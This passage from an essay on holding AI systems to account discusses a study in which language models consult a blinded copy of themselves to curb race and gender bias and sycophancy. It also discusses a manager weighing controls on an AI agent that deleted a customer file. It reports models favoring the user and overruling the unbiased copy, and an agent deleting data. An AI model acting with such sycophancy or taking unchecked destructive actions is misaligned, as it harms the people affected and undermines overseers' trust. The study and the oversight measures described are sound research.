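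Adams gives an example of an error that testing can miss. Suppose a hospital uses a model to estimate which pneumonia patients are likely to die, so that it can admit them and treat the rest as outpatients. The model has learned that patients with asthma are at lower risk. This was true in its training records because those patients had gone to intensive care and received especially aggressive treatment, but the hospital would now send them home. Testing the model on more records of the same kind would only have confirmed the error. A trial with real patients might have exposed it, but could have harmed them. Anyone with a basic knowledge of lung disease would have been suspicious at once on learning that the model treated asthma as a sign of lower risk. So regulators may sometimes need to know what information a system relies on, even if they don't need a full account of how it works.

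### Asking a copy that doesn't know

It may be fair to ask more of a system just because it can do more, since we treat people this way. If someone is drowning, we expect more of a strong swimmer on the bank than of a weak one, because both should do what they can at a reasonable risk and the strong swimmer can do more.

A language model can judge the same case again with no memory of a detail it saw the first time, which would be a very useful ability in a human official. A recruiter who has seen an applicant's name can't find out what she would have decided without seeing it. Research on hindsight bias shows that people are bad at estimating what they would have thought if they hadn't known something, even when they are paid to get it right. The company could ask another recruiter who hasn't seen the name, but that would be a different person's opinion.

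Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, gave two models, GPT-4.1 and the small Qwen2.5-7B, a way around this problem. They adapted 65 scenarios from an earlier dataset. In each, someone must make a yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. They varied the person's race and gender, wrote a version of each scenario that mentioned neither, and compared how strongly the models favored "yes" in each version. On average, mentioning race and gender shifted Qwen's answer enough to turn a 50 percent chance of "yes" into about 79 or 21 percent. GPT-4.1's answer shifted even more.

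Telling the models to answer as if they didn't know the person's race and gender reduced some of the differences between groups, but it moved the answers much further from those the models gave when that information was left out. Like people, the models were bad at answering as if they lacked information they had been given.

Christian and Mazor then let the models send a question to a fresh copy of themselves, which saw only what the model sent. When told to ignore race and gender, or to answer as if they didn't know them, the models consulted a copy in 8 to 35 percent of cases. Qwen failed to remove words such as "he" or "she" from most of its questions. But when the researchers supplied the answer of a copy that had seen a properly edited version, both models overwhelmingly followed it, and the remaining bias toward or against any group was no longer statistically significant.

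The results were more mixed when the models had to take sides in 60 disputes between the user and someone else, such as a roommate. Both models strongly favored whichever side was the user's. When GPT-4.1 saw the verdict of a copy that didn't know which side was the user's, it followed that verdict 79 percent of the time (83 percent when the copy had sided with the user and 76 percent when it hadn't). Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes *knowingly* biased. "Knowingly" may be too strong, since a model can see the copy's verdict and depart from it without recognizing that as bias. But the procedure does leave a record that an inspector can read of each time a model overrules its copy.

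Both models are well behind the best ones of late 2026. The method also works only if someone can say in advance which information shouldn't matter, and sometimes a fair decision requires knowing more about a person. But where the method works, it requires little more than some extra computing. It could be reasonable to require a bank that lets a model decide on loans to use it, even though no loan officer could do the same.

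Examining a machine may also invade no one's privacy. Günther and Kasirzadeh mention, but don't develop, the point that people have a right to privacy which machines lack. Even if a brain scan could reveal why a loan officer denied someone a loan, her employer would need a very good reason to insist on the scan.

Greater ability doesn't justify every demand, though. If a strict rule keeps out a system that would make better decisions than the officials who now make them, applicants and patients are worse off. Kempt and colleagues therefore compare AI with what doctors actually do, including their use of rules of thumb, and not with an ideal diagnosis that doctors rarely if ever achieve. A regulator who holds a machine to a stricter standard should be able to explain how the public benefits.

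### One standard for acting and two for trust

A manager whose clerk and AI agent each deleted a customer file should ask the same questions about both to find out whether they did it intentionally. Did the deletion serve a goal that the clerk or the agent had? Would they have left the file alone if the customer's case had still been open? Her evidence will differ, since she can rerun the agent's task but has to judge the clerk by the clerk's habits and other decisions. The standard should still be the same for both.

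The manager can reasonably set different terms for the clerk and the agent when she decides who may go on deleting files. The clerk has worked there for years, her colleagues would notice if she started behaving oddly, and she could lose her job, so the manager might only ask her to check with someone before deleting customer records. The manager might let the agent practice on a copy of the folder first, and she might keep everything it deletes for a month and test it again whenever the developer replaces the model. A full disk is a reason to delete something but not a reason to delete a particular file, so she could also use a check that isn't possible with the clerk and have the agent ask a copy of itself that hasn't seen the storage warning whether that file should go.

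If the agent would have deleted the file regardless of what the folder contained about the customer's case, the manager has reason both to doubt that it acted intentionally and to take away its access. But many of her reasons for caution have nothing to do with whether the agent acted intentionally. Even if a new version responds to reasons as well as the old one did, she should still test it before giving it access to the files. And if she discovers that the clerk has been quietly deleting complaints about herself, she will take away the clerk's access too, precisely because the clerk did it on purpose.
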